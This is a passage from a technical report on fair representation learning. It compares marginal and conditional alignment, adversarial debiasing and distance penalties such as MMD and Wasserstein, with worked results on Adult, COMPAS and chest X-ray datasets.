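| 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.197 | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.278 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.196 | 0.090 | 0.106 | 0.286 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.200 | 0.095 | 0.106 | 0.295 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.236 | 0.124 | 0.112 | 0.360 | 0.169 |

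The adversary reduced the demographic parity gap as intended, from 0.189 to 0.028, but the accuracy gap barely moved, from 0.115 to 0.112. The error rate rose by about four percentage points for each sex, raising the sum of the two from 0.275 to 0.360. At a weight of 50, the model was wrong for 12.4% of women, while a model that always answered "no" would be wrong for only 11.3%.

The accuracy gap fell by about 0.01 at the middle weights and then rose again. With one result per weight, a change of that size could come from the randomness of training, so the results support a weaker claim than the gradual decrease Zhao and Gordon describe. They attribute the slow decline to noise and to the difference between the groups' optimal rules, but this explanation is hard to test because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the gap and nobody measured either factor.

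The sum of errors is well above the lower bound at every weight, so the bound does not explain the extra errors either. Between weights of 5 and 50, the demographic parity gap hardly changed, but the sum of errors rose by 0.065. Most of the extra error at the highest weight therefore came from the training, which removed useful information for almost no further gain in parity.

### Why conditional alignment lifts the bound

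A perfect representation Z, one equal to the true label, is conditionally aligned whatever the base rates are, because everyone with the same label has the same Z. Marginal alignment rules this representation out whenever base rates differ between groups.

Between these extremes, the lower bound depends on how well the model predicts. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, start from the identity that holds under equalized odds, where TPR is the true positive rate:

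demographic parity gap = base-rate gap × |TPR − FPR|

Putting this into Zhao and Gordon's approximate bound yields

Err0 + Err1 ≥ base-rate gap × (1 − |TPR − FPR|)

The right-hand side shrinks as the model improves and is zero for a perfect model. An aligned model for Adult with an FPR and FNR of 0.18 has a TPR − FPR of 0.64, so its error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 0.071. With demographic parity, the minimum would be 0.197 for every model.

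The errors can't add up to less than the lower bound, so a small bound is necessary for low error, but it isn't sufficient. The model in this example has errors that add up to 0.36, five times the minimum. Another model could pick 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women at random and predict that they are high earners. Its demographic parity gap would equal the base-rate gap, so the bound would be zero, but it would be wrong for 43% of men and 20% of women. Conditional alignment removes an obstacle to accuracy, but Z must still carry information about the label. Zhao and Gordon leave open whether some condition on the demographic parity gap could guarantee a low sum of errors.

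### A comparison on seven prediction tasks

In September 2026, Parikh and colleagues directly compared the two kinds of alignment on five tabular datasets and on two diagnosis tasks, edema and an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), from the CheXpert collection of chest X-rays. The tabular datasets are Adult, COMPAS, Taiwan credit, the Dutch census, and Communities and Crime. The label is defaulting on a card payment in Taiwan credit and having a high-level occupation in the Dutch census. In Communities and Crime, each record is a US community instead of a person, the label is a violent crime rate above the median, and the groups are communities with a smaller or larger share of black residents.

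To widen the base-rate gaps, the researchers deleted half or three-quarters of the positive examples from the group with the lower base rate. They also created a version with equal base rates. For the X-rays, they deleted half of the positive images of women. They trained each model with three random seeds. The encoders were normalizing flows, which are invertible neural networks that can map two groups' distributions onto each other. The researchers set the alignment to full strength, or nearly full strength for the X-rays.

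The table shows the averages after deleting half of the positive examples. Each cell gives the results for the ordinary model, marginal alignment and conditional alignment, in that order. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The base rates come from the training data, except for the X-ray tasks, where they come from the test data.

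| Task | Base rates | AUROC | Demographic parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.06, 0.31 | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.20, 0.62 | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 |
| COMPAS | 0.24, 0.54 | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.12, 0.25 | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 |
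| Communities and Crime | 0.15, 0.69 | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.43 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 |
| Edema | 0.21, 0.31 | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.15 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.09, 0.16 | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.13 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 |

Marginal alignment nearly removed the demographic parity gap on every task, but on the tabular data it lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19. Conditional alignment lowered AUROC by at most 0.03 and gave the smallest equalized-odds gap on six of the seven tasks. Marginal alignment also reduced the equalized-odds gap on COMPAS and both X-ray tasks, but by less than conditional alignment did.

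The exception is Communities and Crime, where both kinds of alignment raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.20 to 0.28. The dataset has only 1,994 communities, 400 of them in the test set, and the result for conditional alignment had a standard deviation of 0.16 across seeds. The increase could easily be due to chance, but there is no evidence here that conditional alignment helps.

Parikh and colleagues report overall accuracy, the sum of the groups' errors and the equalized-odds gap, but not each group's accuracy or the accuracy gap. The equalized-odds gap doesn't determine the accuracy gap, which also depends on the difference in base rates. On Adult, an equalized-odds gap of 0.08 and a base-rate gap of 0.25 are consistent with a tiny accuracy gap or a large one, depending on how far FPR and FNR differ. The researchers also compared the sum of errors with the lower bound in all 2,040 evaluations,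 and no model fell below it. The bound holds arithmetically for any set of test cases, so this result confirms the calculations but adds nothing to the proof.

The paper's appendix lists results for each seed, which match the averages above for the ordinary and marginally aligned models but not for conditional alignment. On Adult, the three seeds for conditional alignment have equalized-odds gaps of 0.41, 0.41 and 0.48, while the reported average is 0.08. These gaps would be worse than the ordinary model's 0.28. On COMPAS, the seeds all have a gap of 0.12, while the reported average is 0.04. The AUROC values and the amount of group information left in Z also differ, so the two sets of results probably come from different settings of the flow. If so, the success of conditional alignment on Adult depends heavily on choosing the right settings.

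The results also depend on the cut-off above which a score counts as a positive prediction. Parikh and colleagues chose the cut-off that maximised TPR − FPR on validation data, which was 0.17 for both aligned models on Adult. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the equalized-odds gap of the marginally aligned model falls from 0.40 to 0.06, the same as for conditional alignment. This smaller gap is not a useful improvement, because the model's accuracy is then 78%, about what it would get by always predicting "no". Models that almost always give the same prediction have small gaps of every kind except the accuracy gap.

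Better-known methods mostly failed to align the X-ray representations. After either marginal or conditional adversarial training, a separate model could still predict patients' sex from Z with an AUROC of about 0.95 for edema. Parikh and colleagues also tried 51 configurations of various methods, with a single seed each. Some brought prediction of sex close to chance, usually at the expense of diagnostic performance. The flows also left some information about sex. For edema, conditional alignment lowered the AUROC for sex among patients with the same label from 0.98 in the ordinary model to 0.59. All of these comparisons therefore concern approximate alignment.

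### The cost in calibration

A risk score is calibrated within a group if, for example, 30% of the members who receive a score of 30% turn out to be positive. Conditional alignment generally destroys this property when base rates differ. The bank encoder from the first section gives the code "strong" to 80% of applicants who would repay and 10% of those who would default. Among applicants with a strong code, 40 of 45 (89%) would repay in group 0, and 24 of 31 (77%) in group 1. The predictor receives the same code for both groups and must give the same score, so the score is too low for group 0, too high for group 1, or both.

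Parikh and colleagues measured the effect on calibration by subtracting the average predicted probability from the actual base rate in each group and comparing the groups. On Adult, the difference between men and women was 0.02 for the ordinary model, 0.23 after marginal alignment and 0.15 after conditional alignment. The marginally aligned model overestimated women's chance of a high income by 11.6 percentage points on average and underestimated men's by 11.2 points. On the Dutch data, where the ordinary model was already poorly calibrated, the three values were 0.22, 0.44 and 0.23. On COMPAS they were 0.13, 0.24 and 0.20. Conditional alignment harmed calibration less than marginal alignment did in every task, but the harm was still substantial on Adult.

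This is a serious problem if people use the score itself, as a doctor might when explaining a patient's risk. It matters less if they use only the yes-or-no decision. Parikh and colleagues point out that calibrated scores can still lead to decisions with equal error rates, so calibration conflicts with aligning the whole score but not with equalized odds at one cut-off.

Another concern about conditional alignment is that people with the same label may differ in ways that matter. Suppose a label records only whether a patient has a disease, and patients with the disease tend to be more severely ill in one group than in the other. To give both groups the same distribution of Z, the encoder must give some patients the same code as less severely ill patients in the other group. The code then hides the difference in severity, and a doctor who relies on it could set the wrong priorities.

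### Aligning the score instead of the representation

If the designer controls the predictor as well as the encoder, aligning the predictor's final score may be enough. On the Dutch data, Parikh and colleagues found that aligning the score marginally gave an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.71 for aligning the whole representation Z, with about the same demographic parity gap. Aligning the score conditionally gave an AUROC of 0.88 and an equalized-odds gap of 0.024, almost the same as the 0.89 and 0.028 from aligning Z conditionally. A single number is easier to align than a whole representation, but the guarantee then covers only that score, not any new predictor that a later user builds on Z.

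The researchers tried a weaker constraint, training a model to give both groups the same average score among people with the same label. The averages matched, but the equalized-odds gap stayed between 0.05 and 0.08, no better than the ordinary model's 0.055. Two distributions with the same average can have different shares of people above a cut-off, and those shares determine the error rates.

### When the base rates shift

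Parikh and colleagues also trained models on data with equal base rates and tested them on data with increasingly unequal ones. The marginally aligned model's demographic parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19. The conditionally aligned model's equalized-odds gap stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03, while its demographic parity gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32. These results agree with Asiaee and Aryan's analysis and come from real records instead of synthetic ones. The shift was still artificial, because it was made by deleting positive examples at random. This leaves the distribution of features among positives unchanged, which is the assumption under which conditional alignment is guaranteed to survive.

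The accuracy gap between groups can change even when each group's error rates within each class stay the same. Measuring accuracy parity only on the balanced data would miss a gap that opened once the groups' base rates diverged.

### Asking for both kinds of alignment

A designer might hope to combine the two, and with equal base rates that is possible. With unequal ones, Matsui Smola and Smola extend the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds to whole representations: one with both kinds of alignment carries no information about the label at all. They also show how much information is possible when both hold approximately. For a yes-or-no decision, their result becomes

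|TPR − FPR| ≤ (demographic parity gap + equalized-odds gap) / base-rate gap

in each group. If the two gaps on the right add up to 0.05, then TPR − FPR can be at most 0.25 on Adult, where they measure a base-rate gap of 0.199. On COMPAS, with a gap of 0.132, it can be at most 0.38. When they trained three kinds of fair encoder on these datasets and on Californian income data, most of the resulting models were well below this limit, so in practice the trade-off was worse than the theory requires.

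For decisions with exactly equal error rates, the same identity gives a lower bound on the overall error. Let p be the base rate of the whole population. The overall error is p × (1 − TPR) + (1 − p) × FPR, which is at least the smaller of p and 1 − p times (1 − TPR + FPR). Since |TPR − FPR| equals the demographic parity gap divided by the base-rate gap,

overall error ≥ min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − demographic parity gap / base-rate gap)

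When p is at most one half, a model reaches this minimum if it makes no false positives. The factor min(p, 1 − p) is the error rate of always giving the more common answer, so a model with equal error rates and nearly equal selection rates across groups can be only slightly more accurate than one that always gives that answer.

On Adult, p is 0.246. Zhao and Gordon's network, trained with an adversary weight of 5, had a demographic parity gap of 0.032. A model with that gap and equal error rates for men and women would be wrong for at least 20.6% of people. The network was wrong for only 16.6%, so its error rates can't have been equal.

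Suppose a designer requires equal false positive and false negative rates for men and women, and allows a demographic parity gap of 0.05. The most accurate model possible under these constraints has no false positives and identifies a quarter of the high earners of each sex. It misclassifies 23.1% of men and 8.4% of women, or 18.4% of people overall. Its accuracy gap of 0.147 is wider than the 0.115 of the network with no correction.

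## Aligning by training against an adversary

A designer who wants conditional alignment has only samples from the distributions of Z. Adversarial training avoids estimating those distributions directly by adding an extra classifier, the adversary, that predicts each person's group from Z. If the groups' distributions differ, a good adversary can use the difference to predict group, and its gradients show how to change the encoder to remove it. Training aims for a Z from which the adversary can do no better than chance.

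### The parts and the objective

Adversarial training adds two neural networks to the encoder and the predictor, the second of them optional:

- The adversary turns Z into a probability that the person belongs to group 1.
- The decoder reconstructs X from Z, so that Z keeps information for later tasks and not only for predicting Y.

Training a decoder to rebuild X can undermine the adversarial training, because rebuilding X accurately requires information about the group. *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (Wang, Koike-Akino and Erdogmus, 2018) avoids this by giving the decoder the sensitive attribute as a separate input, so Z doesn't need to contain it.

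The predictor and the adversary each have a loss, usually cross-entropy. This is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the network gave to the true answer. A network that always answers 50% has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. The joint objective is

prediction loss − λ × adversary's loss

plus a weighted reconstruction loss if there is a decoder. The encoder, predictor and decoder minimise this objective. The adversary maximises it, which amounts to minimising its own loss. The weight λ sets how much predictive accuracy the designer will give up for alignment.

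### One training step

1. Draw a batch of records with features, true labels and groups.
2. Run the encoder, feed Z to the predictor and the adversary, and compute both losses.
3. Holding the adversary fixed, change the predictor's weights to reduce the prediction loss, and the encoder's weights to reduce the whole objective.
4. Holding the encoder fixed, change the adversary's weights to reduce the adversary's loss.

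After many such steps, the designer keeps the encoder and discards the adversary and the decoder. Alternating updates are still used, for example in *FairITR* (2026), a method for choosing treatments fairly, which has a separate optimizer for each side.

The gradient reversal layer, from *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), merges steps 3 and 4. It sits between the encoder and the adversary and has no weights. On the forward pass it copies Z unchanged. On the backward pass it multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ before passing it to the encoder. Suppose increasing one number in Z would raise the prediction loss at a rate of 0.3 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.2, and λ is 2. The encoder receives a gradient of 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = −0.1, so the update increases that number, even though this makes prediction slightly worse.

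Because this layer already reverses the sign, the designer must add the adversary's loss to the prediction loss instead of subtracting it. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), a longer account of the same method, subtracts it in the formula for the combined loss. As written, that formula would train the adversary to guess wrongly and the encoder to make the group easier to guess. The paper's separate update rules are correct, but they also multiply the adversary's own step by λ, so a small λ slows the adversary down. If λ acts only inside the layer, the adversary learns at full speed whatever the value of λ.

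### What the adversary's accuracy proves

Treat the adversary as a rule that answers "group 1" whenever Z falls in some set S. Its balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracies in the two groups:

½ × [P(Z in S | A = 1) + 1 − P(Z in S | A = 0)]

The difference between the two probabilities can be at most the total variation distance between the groups' distributions, and the best choice of S reaches that limit. Therefore

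best balanced accuracy = (1 + total variation distance) / 2

In the earlier example with three codes, the distance was 0.30. The best adversary assigns the first code to the group in which half the people have it, and the other two codes to the other group. It is right for 50% of one group and 80% of the other, for a balanced accuracy of 65%.

An adversary that is not the best possible gives only a lower bound on the distance. A balanced accuracy of 60% means the distance is at least 0.20, but at 50% the bound is zero. Suppose Z consists of two bits, which are equal for everyone in group 0 and different for everyone in group 1, with all four combinations equally common. A logistic regression reaches its lowest loss on this data by ignoring Z and predicting a 50% probability for everyone, so it passes no gradient to the encoder. But a rule that compares the two bits identifies every person's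 group, so the distance is actually 1.

The recommender-systems paper *When Popularity Fails* (2026) derives the conditional version of this link for a cross-entropy adversary. When the adversary also receives the label and is optimal, the encoder minimises a Jensen–Shannon divergence that is zero only if the conditional distributions are exactly aligned. The paper also states that training converges to this point, but the derivation assumes an optimal adversary throughout training, and a network that takes one gradient step per batch is not optimal.

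### The first fair adversaries

In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) applied the method to fairness. They took it from domain adaptation, where a model must work on data from a new source, and treated each group as a source. Their adversary received only Z because their goal was demographic parity.

Training the adversary to its optimum after every change to the encoder was unrealistic, so they alternated single updates to each. (Their published pseudocode mistakenly swaps the two sets of parameters on the left-hand side of the update lines.) The main difficulty they described was that the encoder gets weak gradients from an adversary that is too good and uninformative ones from an adversary that is too poor. They therefore tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy passed about 90% and pausing the encoder when that accuracy fell below about 60%,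 which sometimes improved the results. On Adult, however, an adversary that always predicts "man" is right 67% of the time, so it would never trigger the second rule. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem.

One experiment compared 100 random settings of an adversarial method with 100 of Zemel and colleagues' prototype method on each of five splits of two datasets. The adversarial method achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity over most of the range. Giving the adversary more weight reduced the demographic parity gap only up to a point.

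### A separate objective for each fairness criterion

In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) argued that the adversary's objective should measure the quantity that the fairness criterion limits, which cross-entropy can fail to do when one group is much larger. In their example, 95% of people belong to group 0, and Z is a single bit that equals 1 for 3.2% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. The total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of Z is 0.368. But group 0 is still the majority among people with Z = 1, with 3% of the population against 2%, so an adversary that picks the likelier group answers "group 0" for everyone. It is right 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%. Answering "group 1" whenever Z = 1 lowers plain accuracy to 94% but raises balanced accuracy to 68.4%, the highest possible.

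The cross-entropy adversary in this example still passes some gradient to the encoder, because it gives group 1 a probability of 3% when Z = 0 and 40% when Z = 1. But the signal is weak, since using Z lowers the adversary's loss by only 0.032, from 0.199 to 0.167. If the two groups counted equally, it would lower the loss by 0.115.

For equalized odds, Madras and colleagues divide the data into four cells by group and true label. The adversary receives both Z and the label and outputs a number between 0 and 1 as its guess of the group. Its score is

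2 − (m00 + m01 + m10 + m11)

where each m is the average absolute error of the guesses in one cell. The adversary maximises this score and the encoder minimises it. A perfect adversary scores 2, and one that always answers 0.5 scores 0. The best possible score equals the total variation distance among people with a negative label plus the distance among people with a positive label.

They proved that this best score limits the unfairness of every predictor built on Z. Any predictor can be turned into an adversary by using its answers as guesses about the group, reversed within a label where necessary. That adversary's score is the groups' difference in FPR plus their difference in FNR. The best adversary scores at least as much, so the equalized-odds gap can't exceed the best score. The guarantee depends on how closely the trained adversary approximates the best one.

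The proof also shows why the adversary should receive Z. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the adversary receives only the prediction and the label, so it can constrain only that one predictor.

### Testing the representation on new tasks

Madras and colleagues tested this on the insurance and hospital records of more than 60,000 patients. They grouped patients by whether they were over 70. The training label was whether a patient's Charlson index, a measure of the risk of death, was above zero. They trained an encoder with the equalized-odds adversary and a decoder, but no predictor, and then froze the encoder. They then trained ordinary networks on Z for about 20,000 other patients to predict ten new labels, each recording whether the patient had made an insurance claim for a particular kind of condition.

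The table averages their results over the ten tasks. Their gap is the sum of the differences in FPR and FNR, so it can exceed the equalized-odds gap used elsewhere in this report.

| Source of the representation | Average gap |
|---|---|
| None (a network trained directly on the records) | 0.261 |
| Ordinary network trained on the Charlson label | 0.244 |
| Network with a fairness penalty on its predictions | 0.232 |
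| Adversary that received the prediction and the label | 0.249 |
| Adversary that received Z and the label | 0.158 |

The adversary with access to Z gave the smallest gap on seven of the ten tasks and lost only slightly more accuracy than the other transferred representations. The paper reports in its text an average improvement of about 20% over the network trained on the raw records, but the figures for the individual tasks average about 40%.

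No theorem covers this result, because the new labels were only related to the label used for the alignment. The gap was still 0.439 for one group of conditions.

### Three ways to condition on the label

An adversary that receives only Z penalises representations that are already conditionally aligned. The bank's encoder from the first section is exactly conditionally aligned, but it gives the code "strong" to 45% of group 0 and 31% of group 1, so an adversary can predict the group with a balanced accuracy of 57%. Training would push the encoder away from this solution. There are three ways to prevent this, and some methods combine them.

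Zhao and colleagues train one adversary on the records with negative labels and another on those with positive labels, and they train the predictor with a balanced loss. Under exact alignment, each adversary does no better than chance on its own records. With many labels, this design takes a lot of computation, and each adversary has little data to learn from. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness*, ruled it out for their own problem, which was alignment among people in the same occupation, a variable with 14 values in the Adult dataset.

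A single adversary can receive the label along with the representation Z, so one network handles any number of labels, or even a continuous conditioning variable. But when base rates differ, the label itself reveals something about the group, so exact alignment doesn't bring the adversary down to chance. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) makes the same point about conditioning variables in general. On Adult, the rule "high earners are men, the rest are women" has a balanced accuracy of 60% without using Z. The encoder can't change this part of the adversary's success, so a designer can't use 50% as the stopping point for training.

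Madras and colleagues give the adversary the label and average its loss within each cell, meaning each combination of label and group. Because every cell counts equally, the label alone doesn't help the adversary predict the group, and under exact alignment it can do no better than chance. But examples in small cells get large weights. High-earning women make up 3.7% of the Adult dataset, and each of them counts 12.6 times as much as a low-earning man.

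Xu and colleagues weight each record by the other group's share among people with the same label. The two groups still count equally within each label, but a high-earning woman now counts only 2.2 times as much as a low-earning man. The change also gives low earners as a whole 5.7 times the weight of high earners, so training puts less pressure on the encoder to align the high earners, the people on whom FNR is measured. In their tests on Adult, COMPAS and the Dutch census, the method did about as well on equalized odds as that of Madras and colleagues, and better on Adult.

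All of these designs need the true label and the group for each record the adversary trains on. The trained encoder needs neither, unless the designer also made the group an input, as Madras and colleagues did. Edwards and Storkey's adversary, by contrast, can learn from records without labels.

Each batch must also contain enough people in the smallest cell. Madras and colleagues used batches of 64. On Adult, a random batch of that size contains 2.4 high-earning women on average, and 9% of batches contain none, which leaves that cell's average undefined. The designer can use larger batches or draw a fixed number of records from each cell. Drawing equal numbers changes the mix of labels that the predictor learns from, and therefore its balance between false positives and false negatives, unless the prediction loss uses a separate random batch.

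### Reading the training curves

An adversary's loss is hard to interpret without a reference level, which is the loss of an adversary that learns nothing from Z. If the loss weights the two groups equally, this level is 0.693. On Adult with ordinary cross-entropy, it is 0.632, because an adversary can always predict a 67% chance that each person is a man. If the adversary also receives the income label, the level is 0.607.

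*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that the adversary's loss fell sharply without the adversarial term. With the term, the loss rose and then stabilised, which the paper interprets as a sign that the encoder had removed the information. Two of the failures described below can produce the same plateau.

| Failure | Adversary's loss | Prediction loss |
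|---|---|---|
| Adversary too weak | At the reference level from the start | Close to that of an ordinary model |
| Adversary too strong | Far below the reference level, and stays there | Close to that of an ordinary model |
| Oscillation | Rises and falls without settling | Jumps along with it |
| Collapse | At the reference level | Rises to that of a constant answer (0.558 on Adult) |

A collapse shows up in the prediction loss, but to detect a weak adversary, the designer has to train a new, stronger classifier on the frozen Z. A later section describes this check.

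The adversary's strength matters because of the shape of the cross-entropy loss. The gradient with respect to the adversary's score for a record has the same magnitude as the probability the adversary gave to the wrong group. It is 0.01 if the adversary gives the right group 99%, and 0.5 if it gives each group 50%. An adversary that detects the group information therefore gives the encoder smaller corrections than one that doesn't. Knobbout (2022), in *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking*, identifies this as the root cause of the instability.

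The encoder and adversary can oscillate even when they are well matched. Suppose the encoder has one weight, u, the adversary has one weight, v, and the objective is u × v. The encoder is trained to lower the objective and the adversary to raise it, so the balance point is u = v = 0. With a step size of 0.1, each step subtracts 0.1v from u and adds 0.1u to v. Starting from u = 1 and v = 0, the weights circle the balance point and move 0.5% further from it at every step. After 100 steps, they are 1.64 times as far away as at the start.

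The representation Z collapses when the adversary's term dominates the objective, because a constant Z minimises that term, as Edwards and Storkey point out. On Adult, the predictor then always outputs "no", which gives the accuracy gap of 0.197 calculated earlier.

Instability also makes the results of adversarial training vary between runs. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) compared adversarial debiasing on Adult with a penalty on a distance between distributions. Adversarial training gave an equal-opportunity or equalized-odds measure of 14.2 percentage points with a standard deviation of 8.6, while the penalty gave 2.4 with a standard deviation of 1.2. The penalty's inventors ran this comparison and had little reason to tune the adversary as carefully as their own method. Still, *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) also cites instability,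 along with the lack of formal guarantees, as a reason researchers have turned to other methods.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy for a weak adversary is to train it more, so Xu and colleagues update it several times per batch and the encoder once. They replace the absolute error with the squared error, because combining absolute error with outputs squeezed between 0 and 1 can make gradients vanish. After adversarial training, they freeze the encoder and continue training the predictor alone.

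A single unusual record can give the encoder a very large reversed gradient. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), a paper on speech synthesis, describes capping the size of the adversary's gradient as a safeguard.

Knobbout replaces Edwards and Storkey's pauses with a gradual version called dampening. In each batch, the method calculates

dampening = max(0, adversary's accuracy − guessing accuracy) / (1 − guessing accuracy)

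where guessing accuracy is the share of the larger group. In a batch of 43 men and 21 women, an adversary that is right about 52 people has a dampening of (52 − 43) / (64 − 43) = 0.43. The encoder's adversarial term shrinks as this number approaches 0, which gives a weak adversary time to learn. The adversary's own updates shrink as the number approaches 1.

His method also stacks encoders, an idea he takes from earlier work. After training one encoder, the designer freezes it and trains another on its output. A later encoder can't restore what an earlier one has removed, so each round can only reduce the information about the group, though it also loses other information.

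Knobbout tested this on numerical representations of 25,000 film reviews, aiming to hide whether a review was positive. A new neural network recovered the sentiment from the original representations with 81% accuracy, where chance was 50%. After ordinary adversarial training, its accuracy was 69%, with a standard deviation of 12 points over ten runs. Accuracy fell to 61% with one encoder and dampening (standard deviation 4), and to 53% with three stacked encoders (standard deviation 3).

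Dampening did worse when the groups were unequal in size. In a second test, the encoder was meant to hide which handwritten digits were eights, which make up a tenth of the images. After one encoder with dampening, a new network could still tell whether a digit was an eight 98% of the time, compared with 95% after ordinary adversarial training and 99% with no adversary. Stacking three encoders lowered the network's accuracy to 93%.

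The formula suggests a reason. In the example from Madras and colleagues with a 95% majority, no adversary can be more accurate than one that always guesses the majority group, so the dampening factor is always zero and the encoder is not trained to reduce a distance of 0.368. Using 2 × balanced accuracy − 1 as the dampening factor, computed separately for each label, would fit conditional alignment better, but Knobbout did not test this.

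*Controlled-Minimax* (Luo, Chen and Zhu, 2026) treats instability as an optimisation problem and adds a kind of friction that slows both sides' movements. In a simple game where ordinary training circled indefinitely, training with friction spiralled in to the balance point. The paper proves that, with enough friction, movement near a balance point dies away exponentially. This shows that training settles, but not that it settles on an aligned representation. The larger experiments are on image generation.

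In *A Single-Loop Penalty-based Algorithm for Stochastic Minimax Optimization with Nonlinear Coupled Constraints*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) require the adversary to keep its loss below a fixed limit so that its gradients stay informative. They tested the fairness of this method on a large collection of celebrity photographs. Ordinary adversarial debiasing produced abrupt jumps in accuracy and in the demographic parity gap during training. With the constraint, both changed more smoothly over a wide range of adversarial strengths, and the method had the best fairness scores of those compared.

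The right limit depends on the reference level. *ALDER* (2026) applies the same constraint to Adult with a limit of 0.69. If the sensitive attribute is sex, an adversary that uses only the share of men already has a loss of 0.632, so it can meet the limit without any skill at predicting sex. Meeting a limit below the reference level does require skill, but no adversary can do it once the groups are fully aligned. A designer who uses this constraint therefore has to relax it as alignment improves.

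## Aligning by minimising a distance

Instead of training an adversary, a designer can calculate a distance between the groups' representations from each batch with a fixed formula and add it to the training loss:

prediction loss + λ × distance between the groups' values of Z

The encoder and the predictor both minimise this sum, so there is no adversary that could lag behind the encoder or make the training cycle. For marginal alignment, the designer calculates the distance between the representations of everyone in group 0 and everyone in group 1. For conditional alignment, the designer calculates the distance between the groups separately for each true label and adds the results.

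### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within groups with the average similarity between them. A function called a kernel, k, measures the similarity of two records. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ × squared distance), which is 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The estimate from a batch is

MMD² = mean k within group 0 + mean k within group 1 − 2 × mean k between groups

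where each mean covers all pairs, including each record paired with itself.

Suppose Z is a single number and a batch contains four low earners, two men with values 4 and 6 and two women with values 2 and 8. With the simplest kernel, the linear one, which multiplies two values together, MMD² is the squared difference between the group averages. Both averages are 5, so MMD² is 0. But a predictor that classifies anyone with a value above 7 as a high earner is wrong about one of the two women and neither of the men, so the false positive rates differ by 50 percentage points even though the penalty is zero.

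The Gaussian kernel detects the difference in spread. With γ = 0.1, the three means are 0.835, 0.514 and 0.436, so MMD² is 0.477. With this kernel and unlimited data, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

MMD² depends heavily on γ. At γ = 0.001 the similarity between any two of the four records is close to 1, and MMD² is 0.0002. At γ = 10 the similarity between different records is close to 0, and MMD² is 1. Moving the records slightly then hardly changes MMD², so the encoder receives almost no gradient. A common rule is to set the kernel's width to the median distance between records.

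A small MMD does not guarantee similar error rates. If the men have the values 4 and 6 and the women 4.1 and 6.1, MMD² is only 0.001 at γ = 0.1, but a cut-off at 4.05 gives a positive answer to half the men and all the women. MMD limits how much the average of a smooth function of Z can differ between groups, but a hard cut-off is not smooth. MMD therefore can't replace the total variation distance in the earlier bounds on the accuracy gap.

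### The Variational Fair Autoencoder

*The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) uses MMD to remove the group differences that another technique leaves in the representation Z. An encoder receives each person's features and sensitive attribute and outputs a normal distribution, from which the model draws Z. A decoder rebuilds the features from Z and the sensitive attribute. Training also pulls every person's distribution towards the same standard normal distribution, whatever their group.

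This encourages marginal alignment but doesn't ensure it, because a label that correlates with the sensitive attribute can carry information about that attribute into Z. Louizos and colleagues therefore added a penalty of β × MMD² between the two groups. With more than two groups, they compared each group with the whole population and added the results.

The number of comparisons needed to calculate MMD exactly grows with the square of the batch size. To avoid this, they passed each Z through 500 random cosine functions and compared the groups' average outputs, which approximates MMD with the Gaussian kernel. However, their formula for the cosines divides by γ where it should multiply to match their kernel, so a designer who wants γ = 0.1 and copies the formula gets γ = 10.

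### Why small cells make the estimate noisy

To make MMD conditional, the designer calculates it once among low earners and once among high earners. Each calculation then rests on fewer records. Even if both groups have exactly the same distribution, the estimate above is positive on average, because each record is perfectly similar to itself. Its expected value is

(1/n0 + 1/n1) × (1 − average similarity of two different records)

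where n0 and n1 are the numbers of records in the two groups. If the average similarity is 0.5, the expected penalty under perfect alignment is 0.29 for a batch of 64 from Adult, with about 13 high-earning men and 2 high-earning women. In a batch of 1,024, with about 214 men and 38 women, it is 0.016.

The encoder can reduce this leftover penalty by moving the high earners' representations closer together, which does not improve alignment. In the marginal version, the penalty draws everyone's representations together and pushes Z towards collapse. Leaving out the self-pairs makes the estimate correct on average, but with only two women, their average similarity then comes from a single pair, so the estimate varies widely between batches.

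### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other. In its transport form, it is the smallest average distance over all ways of matching the probability in one group to the probability in the other:

W = minimum over matchings of the average |z − z′|

For single numbers, the best matching pairs them in order. In the first example, 4 goes with 2 and 6 with 8, so W = (2 + 2) / 2 = 2.

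The second form gives the same number without any matching:

W = maximum over f of (average of f in group 1 − average of f in group 0)

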